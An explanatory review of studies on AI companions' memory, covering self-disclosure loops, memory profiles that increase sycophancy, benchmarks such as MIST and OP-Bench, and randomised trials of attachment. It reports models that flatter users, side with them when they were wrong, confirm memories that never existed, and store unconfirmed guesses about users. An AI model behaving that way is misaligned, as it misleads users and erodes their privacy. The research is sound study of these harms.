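According to a long-standing theory in psychology, people grow close by gradually telling each other more about themselves. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar pattern between 24 university students and InteLLA, a voice agent. Each student had ten daily conversations of about five minutes. InteLLA searched its record of earlier conversations at every turn, and from the second day it opened by mentioning something the student had said before.

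After each session, the students rated ten statements from 1 to 7. Two of them, that InteLLA remembered past conversations and that it "understands me", measured perceived memory, meaning how well users feel the agent remembers them. Two more measured how comfortable the student felt discussing a wide range of topics and deeply personal matters. The researchers call this self-disclosure, but it measures willingness to disclose, since a student could feel comfortable without revealing anything.

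Comfort rose by about 0.08 points per session, or 0.7 over the ten sessions. It was the only one of the study's five ratings with a reliable upward trend. Perceived memory stayed flat, although InteLLA had more to remember every day.

To see whether feeling remembered came before feeling comfortable, Sumida and colleagues used a lagged model, which predicts one session's rating from the ratings of the session before:

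$$D_{t+1} = \alpha + \beta M_t + \rho D_t + \gamma t + \text{error}$$

- $D_{t+1}$ is the student's comfort with disclosure in the next session.
- $M_t$ and $D_t$ are perceived memory and comfort in the current session.
- $\alpha$ is the student's own usual level, so the model doesn't compare a talkative student with a reserved one.
- $\gamma t$ allows for a steady trend over the ten sessions.

A positive $\beta$ means that students who felt better remembered than usual in one session were more comfortable in the next than their earlier comfort and the general trend would predict. The estimate was 0.165 on a standardised scale, so perceived memory one standard deviation higher went with comfort about a sixth of a standard deviation higher in the next session. This link is modest, but chance would rarely produce one as strong ($p = 0.001$).

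Students also felt better remembered in a session if they had enjoyed the previous one or had found InteLLA more familiar in it. The link from enjoyment to perceived memory (0.343) was twice as strong as the link from perceived memory to comfort. So a user's sense of being remembered is a poor measure of what the software has stored, as the ratings from Lita's users also showed.

Feeling remembered had no reliable direct link to enjoying the next session, but it had an indirect one. Students who felt remembered were more comfortable disclosing next time, and students who were more comfortable in a session enjoyed it more (0.497). Multiplying the strengths of these two links gives 0.082, with a plausible range from 0.029 to 0.155. The second link is less convincing than the first because students rated comfort and enjoyment on the same questionnaire, and a good conversation could have raised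 both ratings.

A sample of 24 students is less of a problem here than it would be in a survey, because the model compares each student with herself across 202 pairs of sessions and so can detect a pattern that is fairly consistent within people. It can't show how common that pattern is among other users, and students practising fluent English with a language-learning agent aren't typical users of companions.

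The researchers tested 20 lagged links, so at the usual 5% threshold about one would be expected to appear significant by chance. The link from perceived memory to comfort remains significant after a strict correction for this, but the link from comfort back to perceived memory ($p = 0.033$) does not, and it also fell short of significance when they reanalysed the data. There is therefore better evidence that feeling remembered encourages disclosure than that disclosure makes people feel remembered.

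No one varied InteLLA's memory either, so something else could have affected both ratings. Kirk and colleagues did switch memory on and off at random in the British trial described in the next section.

Eighteen of the students also gave interviews, which suggest why a lapse in memory can matter. InteLLA forgot the name of one student's cat and asked the same questions again. After that, the student treated the sessions "more as speaking practice" than as a relationship. When a companion forgets such details, the user may have less reason to tell it anything else.

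### How an agent's guesses become part of the record

Users can also come to disclose more without deciding to. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated this with 300 invented users, each based on one respondent to a US census survey and defined by 24 attributes, such as age, occupation, marital status and health insurance. The model Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. Over 80 sessions, each user brought requests to a support agent that either could or could not consult its memory while talking.

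The software kept a record in both conditions, and a model later tried to infer the 24 attributes from it. On average across four support models, it got 59% right from the conversations with memory and 53% from those without. The researchers gave less weight to overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income. The simulated users revealed more when the agent had memory, even though they wrote about 13% fewer words per session.

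The researchers explain the difference by a loop with three links:

1. **From memory to response.** The agent uses something in its record, often by taking it for granted. If the user once mentioned changing shifts, the agent might suggest a recipe for after a night shift.
2. **From response to user.** The user confirms the assumption, corrects it, declines to discuss it or lets it pass.
3. **From user to memory.** The software summarises the session and stores the result, sometimes including a guess that the user never confirmed.

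The timing of the disclosures fits this explanation. In the first session, and in the opening message of later ones, users disclosed at about the same rate whether or not the agent had memory. The gap appeared only in later sessions, after the agent had replied. From then on, 18.5% of messages to the agent with memory revealed the exact value of an attribute, compared with 12.1% without memory.

Kaneko and colleagues then tested the loop by interrupting it. For ten sessions, starting at session 41, another model edited the agent's replies to remove every mention of some randomly chosen attributes. Users revealed the exact value for the first time for 37 of every 1,000 of these attributes, compared with 58 of every 1,000 attributes left alone.

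Some of that fall is to be expected, because a user can't confirm a remark the agent never made. To measure this immediate effect, the researchers edited single replies and looked only at the user's next message. The fall over ten sessions was 2.3 times the size expected from this effect alone, most likely because each mention leads to a new record, which leads to further mentions.

The simulated users struggled to get out of the loop. If the agent wrongly assumed that a user was married, correcting it would reveal her actual status, and letting it pass could leave the mistake in the record. Declining to answer also revealed information. In runs where users were told not to state their attributes, those without health insurance were more likely to avoid the subject than those with it. After a refusal, the model's next guess moved towards "not covered", which was correct for some users and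 wrong for others.

A small test with real people gave a similar result. Eight adults discussed matters from their own lives with an agent for 30 sessions, and its memory alternated between on and off every five sessions. The researchers told them not to state any of eight attributes directly. Across the group, the model correctly inferred 31 attributes for the first time with memory on and 7 with memory off. For seven of the eight people, it correctly inferred at least one attribute they didn't remember stating. Participants left 80% of the agent's assumptions uncorrected and confirmed 11% of those it made with memory on.

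A study of eight people can show that the effect occurs in real users, but not how large it is. The agent was also an assistant, and the attributes were the kind of facts a census collects. A companion has more reason to bring up the past, so it would probably make more such remarks, and the facts involved would be more personal. The loop was easy to weaken in simulation. When the agent was told not to state or assume the user's attributes unless she raised them, the record revealed roughly as much as it did without memory, and the agent stayed as helpful.

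### How companion users decide what to share

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people about privacy who had experience with companions, mostly Replika. Many said they told their companion more over time. One began with "basic things" and shared more after noticing what the companion could do. Several said their companion's memory and emotional tone made them feel seen or heard, and some of them ended up sharing more than they intended. Another said it was easy to "overshare, especially by mistake".

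Participants were more guarded with general chatbots than with companions. One felt that a companion had something like an identity, while ChatGPT was "the very intelligent box that I put information into". This person was more careful with ChatGPT. If others feel the same way, a company could increase what users disclose just by giving an existing assistant a personality and a continuous memory.

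Participants often trusted the companion and doubted the company that runs it, although both receive the same messages. One reasoned that Replika was safer than a friend because it wouldn't tell anyone. It won't gossip to people she knows, but the company can still keep what she wrote. Another assumed that a deleted chat was "probably not permanent" and that the provider kept a copy. Several still worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it holding too much, because the relationship was based on those conversations.

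The users protected themselves mainly by being careful before sending a message. They used false names or a separate email address, and many withheld photographs. These precautions make it harder to connect a record with a person, but they do little against the loop that Kaneko and colleagues describe, in which the record fills with ordinary details and uncorrected assumptions that nobody thought of as disclosures.

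All 15 interviews took place in early 2025, and the researchers recruited partly from a Reddit community for Replika users. People who had left because of privacy fears would be hard to find there.

### How a stored profile changes advice

The second effect concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. To test it, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then used a model to condense each student's conversations into a memory profile.

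They next gave five models ten requests for advice about everyday conflicts. Each came from a post on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had decided that all ten had. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong. The models answered with no information about the student, with the student's full conversations, or with the memory profile.

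| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

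For the first three models, a short profile increased sycophancy more than the tens of thousands of words it came from, possibly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which a model may treat as a request to be agreeable. The content of the profile seems to have mattered less. Models that understood a student's personality better, as judged by the student, were no more sycophantic, and some models agreed more even after reading conversations that contained nothing about the student.

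Memory doesn't make every model more sycophantic. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, was as sycophantic with memory as without it, though it still sided with the user in about four out of ten cases where the forum had not. Llama 4 Scout was bad at writing profiles, which Jain and colleagues suggest may be why profiles didn't make it more sycophantic. The researchers couldn't test the memory features of commercial products, which may build and use profiles differently.

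They looked separately at whether explanations of political issues reflected a student's views. The explanations moved towards the student's politics by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could work out what those politics were.

### Why notes can mislead more than the conversation they came from

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) reports another reason why condensed memory can cause trouble. Its benchmark, MIST, consists of synthetic conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or a principle that would justify behaving badly. A model later answers a question on which that view would mislead it, given either the whole conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model that had been right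 without any context switched to the answer the user's view favoured.

The effect was small on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 switched 1.1% of the time with the whole conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with the notes. On moral questions, it switched 5.7% of the time with the conversation, 18.1% with Zep's notes, 34.3% with MemOS's and 41.2% with Mem0's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the conversation and 40.2% with Mem0's notes. For both models, the user's words were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from how the memory systems processed those words.

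Much of the difference seems to come from how the notes are extracted. The assistant might have challenged the user's view in the original conversation, but the notes mostly record what the user said. With Mem0, GPT-5.2 switched almost as often when the assistant had criticised the mistaken principle (42.1%) as when it had supported it (43.7%). Zep keeps more of the assistant's side, and with its notes the rate fell from 24.8% after support to 15.7% after criticism.

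A retraction by the user had a much larger effect, lowering the rate with Mem0 to 6.9% when she accepted the criticism during the conversation. The same systems could also improve answers. When the user's belief was correct and the model had been wrong, notes of that belief often led the model to the right answer, in up to 87% of moral questions. So the model was following the user whether she was right or wrong. Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary that included both speakers reduced the rate on moral questions from 41% to 13%, which suggests that much of the problem is avoidable.

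These rates probably overstate what would happen in a companion that has run for months. On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied just over one note on average, usually about the belief being tested. A real store holds many notes on other subjects, so the misleading note would often be missing from the prompt or appear alongside others.

### What the benchmarks measure

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases, each combining stored memories with a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed about 97% of the cases by deferring to the user's stored beliefs or identity. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59%.

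The 97% figure doesn't measure how often models ordinarily give in to users, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations that made models fail and kept the ones that worked best. They also asked each question three times and counted it as a failure if even one answer was bad. GPT-5.2's 59% failure rate could therefore mean that as few as a fifth of its individual answers were sycophantic. But failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the memories did cause part of the problem.

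Pulipaka and colleagues also tried giving the models only memories that closely matched the question. As they made this filter stricter, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate of failure to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. At that point the models were working almost without memory, and a companion can't keep up a relationship that way.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without memory on 1,700 questions about 20 users. The questions tested whether a model is sycophantic, brings up irrelevant personal details, or keeps repeating the same details. Adding memory lowered the models' overall scores by 26% to 61%.

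Three of their sycophancy tests bear closely on companions. The scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the model never gives in:

| What the model should resist | GPT-4o-mini without memory | GPT-4o-mini with four memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact that fits the user's profile | 81 | 38–44 |
| Taking the user's side in a moral or social dilemma | 83 | 43–51 |
| Confirming a memory that doesn't exist | 68 | 22–27 |

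Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more sycophantic with memory, but it was already poor at rejecting false memories without it. Its score was 26 without memory and between 14 and 17 with it. If a user tests her companion by asking whether it remembers an evening they never discussed, it may warmly say yes.

Hu and colleagues conclude that elaborate memory systems do more harm than simply retrieving old passages, which holds for irrelevant details but much less for sycophancy. With GPT-4o-mini, simple retrieval did about as badly as the other systems on all three tests above. Poor extraction is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and models may also give too much weight to anything labelled as memory. After adjusting for length, the models Hu and colleagues examined gave remembered text more than twice as much attention as the user's question (attention measures how strongly a model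 draws on each part of its prompt).

When an agent gives in to a user's claim, it may also save that claim to memory. If the claim is wrong, the mistake could then affect later conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a benchmark for agents that update their own profiles and skills, examines where they save these claims.

### The same quarrel, with and without a profile

One of the ten requests that Jain and colleagues used is about two friends stranded in France by a cancelled flight. The person asking had a visa that allowed them to leave the airport and took a free hotel room. The friend had no visa and spent the 17-hour wait in a noisy, brightly lit area without seats. He was very upset, and the person asks whether it was wrong to leave him there.

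Suppose a user asks about this, and her companion has no stored information about her. It might reply that wanting to sleep was understandable, but that leaving him alone for so long was likely to hurt him, and that she could apologise and ask what would have helped.

Now suppose the companion has a profile of her with the entries "is learning to put her own needs first" and "this friend often makes her feel guilty". The second comes from an earlier quarrel with the friend. The companion had pointed out then that she had been short with him too, but the software saved only her complaint. This time, the companion might tell her that she has worked hard on setting boundaries, that taking the room was a healthy choice, and that his reaction is part of a pattern.

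The second reply sounds more perceptive because it draws on her life. But it is based on no more information about what happened at the airport than the first, and its evidence about the friend is what she said earlier, while she was angry. If she answers that this is typical of him, the software may save that as well. The two effects reinforce each other because feeling understood encourages her to say more about the friend, and each new complaint makes the profile more one-sided.

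A profile can also improve the advice. If it recorded that she has epilepsy and that missing a night's sleep can bring on a seizure, taking the hotel room was sensible, and telling her to apologise for it would be worse advice. The companion might say "you did nothing wrong" in both cases, but it would have a good reason only in this one.

### Why a hidden profile makes advice hard to judge

Reassurance is useful only to the extent that the companion would have responded differently if she had been wrong. A rough calculation with the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much a profile can matter. Suppose she is wrong in half the quarrels she describes, and the companion always supports her when she is right. When she is wrong, a profile raises the chance that it supports her from 30% to about 75%.

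$$P(\text{in the right}\mid\text{reassured}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\times 0.30} \approx 77\% \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\times 0.75} \approx 57\%$$

Before asking, the user had a 50% chance of being in the right. Reassurance from the companion without a profile raises that to 77%, but the same words from the companion with a profile raise it only to 57%. With GPT 5.1, whose rate didn't change significantly, the chance would be about 71% with or without a profile. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, and real quarrels seldom have one person wholly in the right, but the user can't tell which of these situations she is in.

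Participants in Jain and colleagues' study saw, side by side, political explanations written with and without access to their conversations, and rated the two differently about half the time. A companion's user normally sees only one reply, so she can't tell what the companion would have said to a stranger. When the reply agrees with her, she has no particular reason to wonder whether her history influenced it.

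If she could read the entry about her friend, she would recognise her own complaint and could discount advice that relied on it. She could also add what the companion had said at the time, or admit that she had been short with him, the kind of retraction that worked well in MIST. But like any memory page, the profile might be incomplete, and it wouldn't show how strongly the entry had influenced the reply. For an important decision, she would do better to ask the same question of a chatbot that has no memory of her and compare the answers. The second answer wouldn't be neutral either, since every model Jain and colleagues tested sided with the person asking in at least 30% of cases when it had no information about them.

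## What randomised trials found about dependence

A companion that seems to understand its user may become hard to give up. Surveys can't easily show whether companions cause this, because people who are already lonely may use them most. Randomised trials assign people by chance to different versions of an AI, or to another activity, so the groups should be alike at the start. If one group ends up more attached, what it was assigned is probably the reason. The three main trials followed about 3,000 adults for three or four weeks each, and one also switched memory on or off at random.

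### How trials measure dependence

Most measures of dependence are questionnaires. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The trial used one scale for emotional dependence and another for problematic use, and averaged each person's answers into a score from 1 to 5. With such scales, people have to judge their own dependence, and someone who relies heavily on a chatbot may not notice it or want to admit it.

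Separation distress is narrower than dependence. In their trial, Kirk and colleagues measured it by asking participants every Friday to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement could mean anything from mild regret to real distress. Participants also rated how much they relied on the AI between sessions, how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts, and how well it seemed to understand them.

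At the end of the month, participants rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this". This rating is closer to what psychologists mean by wanting, though people don't always act on such intentions.

Some trials measured what participants did. Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either talk to the AI once more to say goodbye or finish immediately. The pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning them more. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) checked whether people were still using Replika four weeks after the paid period ended. Phang and colleagues measured time spent on ChatGPT beyond the required minimum. None of these behaviours proves attachment, since people may say goodbye out of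 politeness or keep using a chatbot because it's useful.

### Five strengths of relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how strongly an AI invites a bond while keeping the rest of its behaviour much the same. They use "relationship-seeking" to mean behaviour such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

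They began by generating thousands of example conversations, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. From these they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that captures the difference between the two kinds of reply inside the model. During a chat, software adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text:

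$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at one layer of the model, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is its strength. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer, and negative values make it colder and more formal. The trial used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Prompting the model to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering it, but participants could have overridden the prompt. The researchers simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, for example by telling the AI to act more like a tool. Prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate test, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking at higher steering settings, with little loss of coherence.

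The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as the vector's strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Participants may therefore have liked the warmer versions partly for their flattery.

Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, and about nine in ten of those stayed to the end. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 400 people used each strength. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to emotional topics, such as health and relationships, and half to debates about UK policy. Another 1,506 people had just one session and answered a survey about a month later, providing a rough baseline.

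### Liking fades while wanting grows

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions (those with positive strengths) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Participants rated the two about equally helpful throughout.

By contrast, the warm versions increased attachment. Separation distress averaged 6 points higher over the month with these versions and rose faster. People who used a warm version ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

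Participants felt less understood as the weeks went by, and the decline was steeper with the warm versions. Excitement fades in human relationships too, but that needn't be a bad sign if the two people come to understand each other better. Participants also grew sadder about parting from the AI, even though they enjoyed it less. Kirk and colleagues had set out to test for this split between liking and wanting.

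Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. Part of the rise may therefore be a reaction to the study ending, rather than the result of attachment building steadily over the month. But the ending can't explain the average difference between the warm and cold versions, because all participants faced it.

The cold versions were colder than the model's ordinary behaviour, so the 6-point difference in separation distress is probably larger than the difference between a warm companion and a normal assistant.

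Engagement, attachment, the sense that the AI was a friend and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5 and were lower with the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off, much as a nearly human robot can. The trial tested only five strengths, so the exact location of the peak is uncertain.

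The researchers also had a model rate 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 on how relationship-seeking their replies were. The ratings had been rising by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the trial's model at a strength of 0.28. Ordinary chatbots were therefore already moving towards the level that produced the most attachment. Engagement peaked at that same level, so a company that tuned a chatbot only to be engaging could reach it without intending to make users attached.

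Of the participants, 44% chose to say goodbye. Their average separation distress was 66, compared with 36 among those who left at once, so the choice seems to reflect attachment. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group said goodbye. But people also said goodbye surprisingly often to the coldest version, and on average the warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

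### The 23% who wanted the AI more and liked it less

To look for the same split in individuals, Kirk and colleagues fitted one line to each person's ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and another to that person's weekly separation distress. They then sorted people by whether each line went up or down:

| | Separation distress rising | Separation distress falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rising** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
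| **Liking falling** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% as showing signals of dependency formation. That label is stronger than the measurement supports, because a person whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone with large changes in both. Each line for sadness is also based on at most four weekly ratings, the last of which came just as the AI was about to disappear.

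The more useful question is how much the type of AI changed the share of people with this pattern. Kirk and colleagues answer it with the number needed to harm, which epidemiologists use to express how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{\text{risk with exposure} - \text{risk without it}}$$

For every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, one additional person showed the pattern. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that the share of people with the pattern was about 21% with cold versions and about 25% with warm ones. Discussing emotional rather than political topics also led to one additional case for every 23 people. The difference was larger when both conditions changed. About 18% of people who discussed political topics with a cold version showed the pattern, compared with about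 27% of those who discussed emotional topics with a warm one, or one additional case for every 11 people.

Nearly one person in five showed the pattern after a month of discussing policy with a deliberately cold AI. Relationship-seeking and emotional conversation made the pattern about 50% more common, but most of the 23% would probably have shown it without them. "Harm" here means only that a person showed this pattern. The trial didn't show that any of them neglected friends, lost sleep or found it hard to stop.

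### No benefit to health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard scales for depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social connection. The warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a plausible range of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so any undetected average effect would be very small.

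People felt about 2.5 points out of 100 better right after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this effect weakened over the month. A user who feels better after each chat could reasonably conclude that the companion is doing her good, even if her general state hasn't changed.

People who had emotional conversations scored slightly lower on emotional health than those who had political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed politics for a month seemed to improve, while those who discussed their feelings stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues suspect that emotional chats take time from something better rather than doing direct damage. This is only a plausible reading, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the one-session and one-month studies.

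### What memory changed

For half of the participants, another model (GPT-4o) summarised every conversation. The summaries covered facts about the user, preferences, emotions, advice the AI had given and anything it had said about itself. From the second day, the software added the summaries to the AI's instructions and told it to use them. For the other half, the AI started each conversation with no knowledge of the earlier ones.

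When asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, people whose AI had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among those whose AI did not. Yet memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the AI, or on their emotional and social health. Kirk and colleagues say that memory improved some markers of the relationship but mostly had null effects.

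Memory shifted ratings of the AI 3 points from "tool" towards "friend" and made AI in general seem 4.5 points more conscious. Relationship-seeking moved the same two ratings by 14.5 and 11 points. The researchers report that relationship-seeking and emotional topics made people more comfortable with disclosure, but they report no such effect from memory. The link that Sumida and colleagues found between feeling remembered and willingness to disclose therefore still lacks firm experimental support.

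A warm manner can pass for memory, which may help explain the weak results. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points higher for personalisation than those with a cold one. Kirk and colleagues call this an illusion of personalisation. But real memory raised the rating by about 50 points, so the illusion can't be the whole explanation. Most participants could apparently tell that their AI remembered them, but this did little to make them more attached.

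With about a thousand people in each group, the trial is good evidence that memory has no large average effect on attachment in the first month of short daily chats. It is much weaker evidence about companions that people have used for years. The AI had at most 20 conversations to remember, or about three hours in total. Half of the participants discussed only public policy, where remembering personal details is of little use. The rest chose from a menu of topics, and few would have told the AI about an operation one day and come back the next hoping that it would ask about it.

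A companion's memory might matter most by giving people a reason to come back, or to stay with one product when a rival offers a better model. The researchers probably also missed any such effect, because they paid participants to come back and participants had no other product to take their history to.

The trial also compared an AI that remembered with one that never had. Users of long-term companions face a different risk, losing a memory they already rely on. Someone might hardly notice the benefit of shared history as it builds up and still be very upset when an update erases it. Researchers could test this by letting people build up a history for a year and then erasing it for a randomly chosen half, but this would deliberately cause the distress they wanted to measure.

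### ChatGPT for 28 days

The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab varied how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about. Some participants typed, some used a voice with an engaging personality, and some used a more distant, professional voice. Within each group, the researchers gave some people a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory, and others a practical one, such as budgeting. The rest could talk about anything. Everyone was supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and could use it for longer. ChatGPT's memory was available in every condition, so the trial can't show what effect memory has.

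*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that none of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. Phang and colleagues found the clearest changes among the heaviest users, who socialised less by the end of the month and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

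Phang and colleagues also report earlier results in which the conditions did differ. For example, voice was associated with less loneliness and less dependence than text. Those results adjusted for how long each person had used ChatGPT, but the condition itself can affect usage time. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the top tenth of users. When an analysis compares people with similar usage, the groups may no longer be alike in other ways, which removes the main advantage of random assignment. The later finding of no significant effects is therefore more reliable.

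The link with heavy use is real, but it doesn't show what caused what. ChatGPT may have made people more dependent, or people having a bad month may have both used it more and seen less of their friends. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any changes in the first few days. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, a far lower share than in the British trial.

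*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial that instead took AI away for two weeks. Loneliness fell and was still lower two weeks later. That supports the view that some AI use makes people lonelier, although at the follow-up the two groups didn't differ significantly in problematic use, emotional state or other measures of well-being. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the British trial, which added a few minutes of conversation to people's days and found no change in social health. Giving up AI altogether probably frees more time than the British trial added, and it affects every use of AI, not only companionship.

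The MIT and OpenAI trial did find a change in whom people wanted to talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compared answers from the start and end of the month about whether participants would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI:

| Assigned topics | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | down 10.3% | up 11.6% |
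| Open-ended | down 5.4% | up 9.5% |
| Practical | little change | little change |

This wasn't one of the four outcomes the researchers had planned to test, so it deserves some caution. It also isn't surprising that people who had practised talking to ChatGPT about personal matters became more willing to do it again. But it fits the British trial, where emotional conversations raised the wish for future AI companionship by 7.5 points. In both trials, the subject of the conversations changed what people later wanted from AI but didn't improve their health.

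Shi and colleagues conclude that regulators should cap memory across emotionally supportive conversations, because memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. That may be true of long relationships, but these trials offer little support for it. Everyone in the ChatGPT trial had memory available. In the British trial, researchers varied memory, and it made little difference.

### Replika against word games

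Of the three main trials, only Guingrich and Graziano's used both a dedicated companion app and a control group with no AI. They asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished did their assigned activity on an average of 6.6 days a week, which the researchers checked using screenshots.

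Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect than the word-game group, at about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a five-point scale, but the difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this desire as one to connect with other people. The statements that participants rated, such as wanting company "right now", don't specify whose company, so some participants may have been thinking of Replika.

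People who had wanted more connection at the start were more likely to see humanlike qualities in Replika, and those who saw more of these qualities were more likely to say that it had helped their social life. However, seeing Replika as more humanlike was not linked to their scores on the social-health scale. A companion may feel more beneficial than the broader measures suggest, as with the brief lift in mood in the British trial. The researchers didn't vary how human Replika seemed, so optimism about technology could also explain why the same people rated it as both more humanlike and more helpful.

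The researchers also compared participants who showed signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness, low self-esteem and mental health conditions, with the rest. The 31 vulnerable Replika users didn't report larger effects than the other 47, but with groups this small, a difference could easily go undetected.

Measured by continued use after the trial, Replika was much less habit-forming than Wordle. Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of the Replika users, 14 (22%) had carried on after the study ended, compared with 40 (62%) of the Wordle players. At the time of the survey, 6 people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing Wordle.

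However, people can have a habit without depending on it, as when someone plays Wordle every morning for years but wouldn't mind losing it. Nobody asked the six remaining Replika users, whose answers would matter most here, how they would feel about losing Replika. The researchers had also told participants not to give Replika sensitive or identifying information, a sensible precaution that probably made a close relationship less likely.

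Other short studies that Guingrich and Graziano summarise had similarly mixed results. Chandra and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 people either to have social and emotional chats with general chatbots or to use AI as usual. After five weeks, the first group had become more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them. In a 2021 study without a control group, Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. As time went on, the participants liked it less and told it less.

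### Why the results differ

The three trials look more contradictory than they are, because each compared AI with something different:

| | Kirk and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Guingrich and Graziano |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,996 British adults, matched to the census | 981 who finished, of 2,539 recruited | 155 who finished, of 183 recruited |
| AI | Llama, steered to be warmer or colder | ChatGPT | Replika |
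| Required use | 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days |
| Comparison | Colder versions, political topics, no memory | Other modes and topics | Word games |
| Attachment or dependence | Higher with warm versions | No significant effect of condition | Fewer carried on than with word games |
| Loneliness or social health | No significant effect of warmth | No significant effect of condition | No significant effect |

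People can want more AI companionship after using a warm AI than after using a cold one, yet still find the warm AI easier to give up than a popular puzzle. The measures also differed: participants reported their future intentions in the British trial and their past behaviour in the Replika trial.

The British and ChatGPT trials are harder to reconcile, because both varied how warm the AI was and only one found an effect on attachment. This is probably because the ChatGPT trial didn't vary warmth as cleanly. Phang and colleagues used a model to detect emotional behaviour in the chatbot's messages, and found more of it in the text condition than with either voice, including the one meant to be engaging. People in the voice conditions could also type. Kirk and colleagues used steering, which gave them a much wider and more reliable range of warmth. They also asked about sadness at parting,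 which a mild attachment could affect long before it raised someone's score on a scale of emotional dependence.

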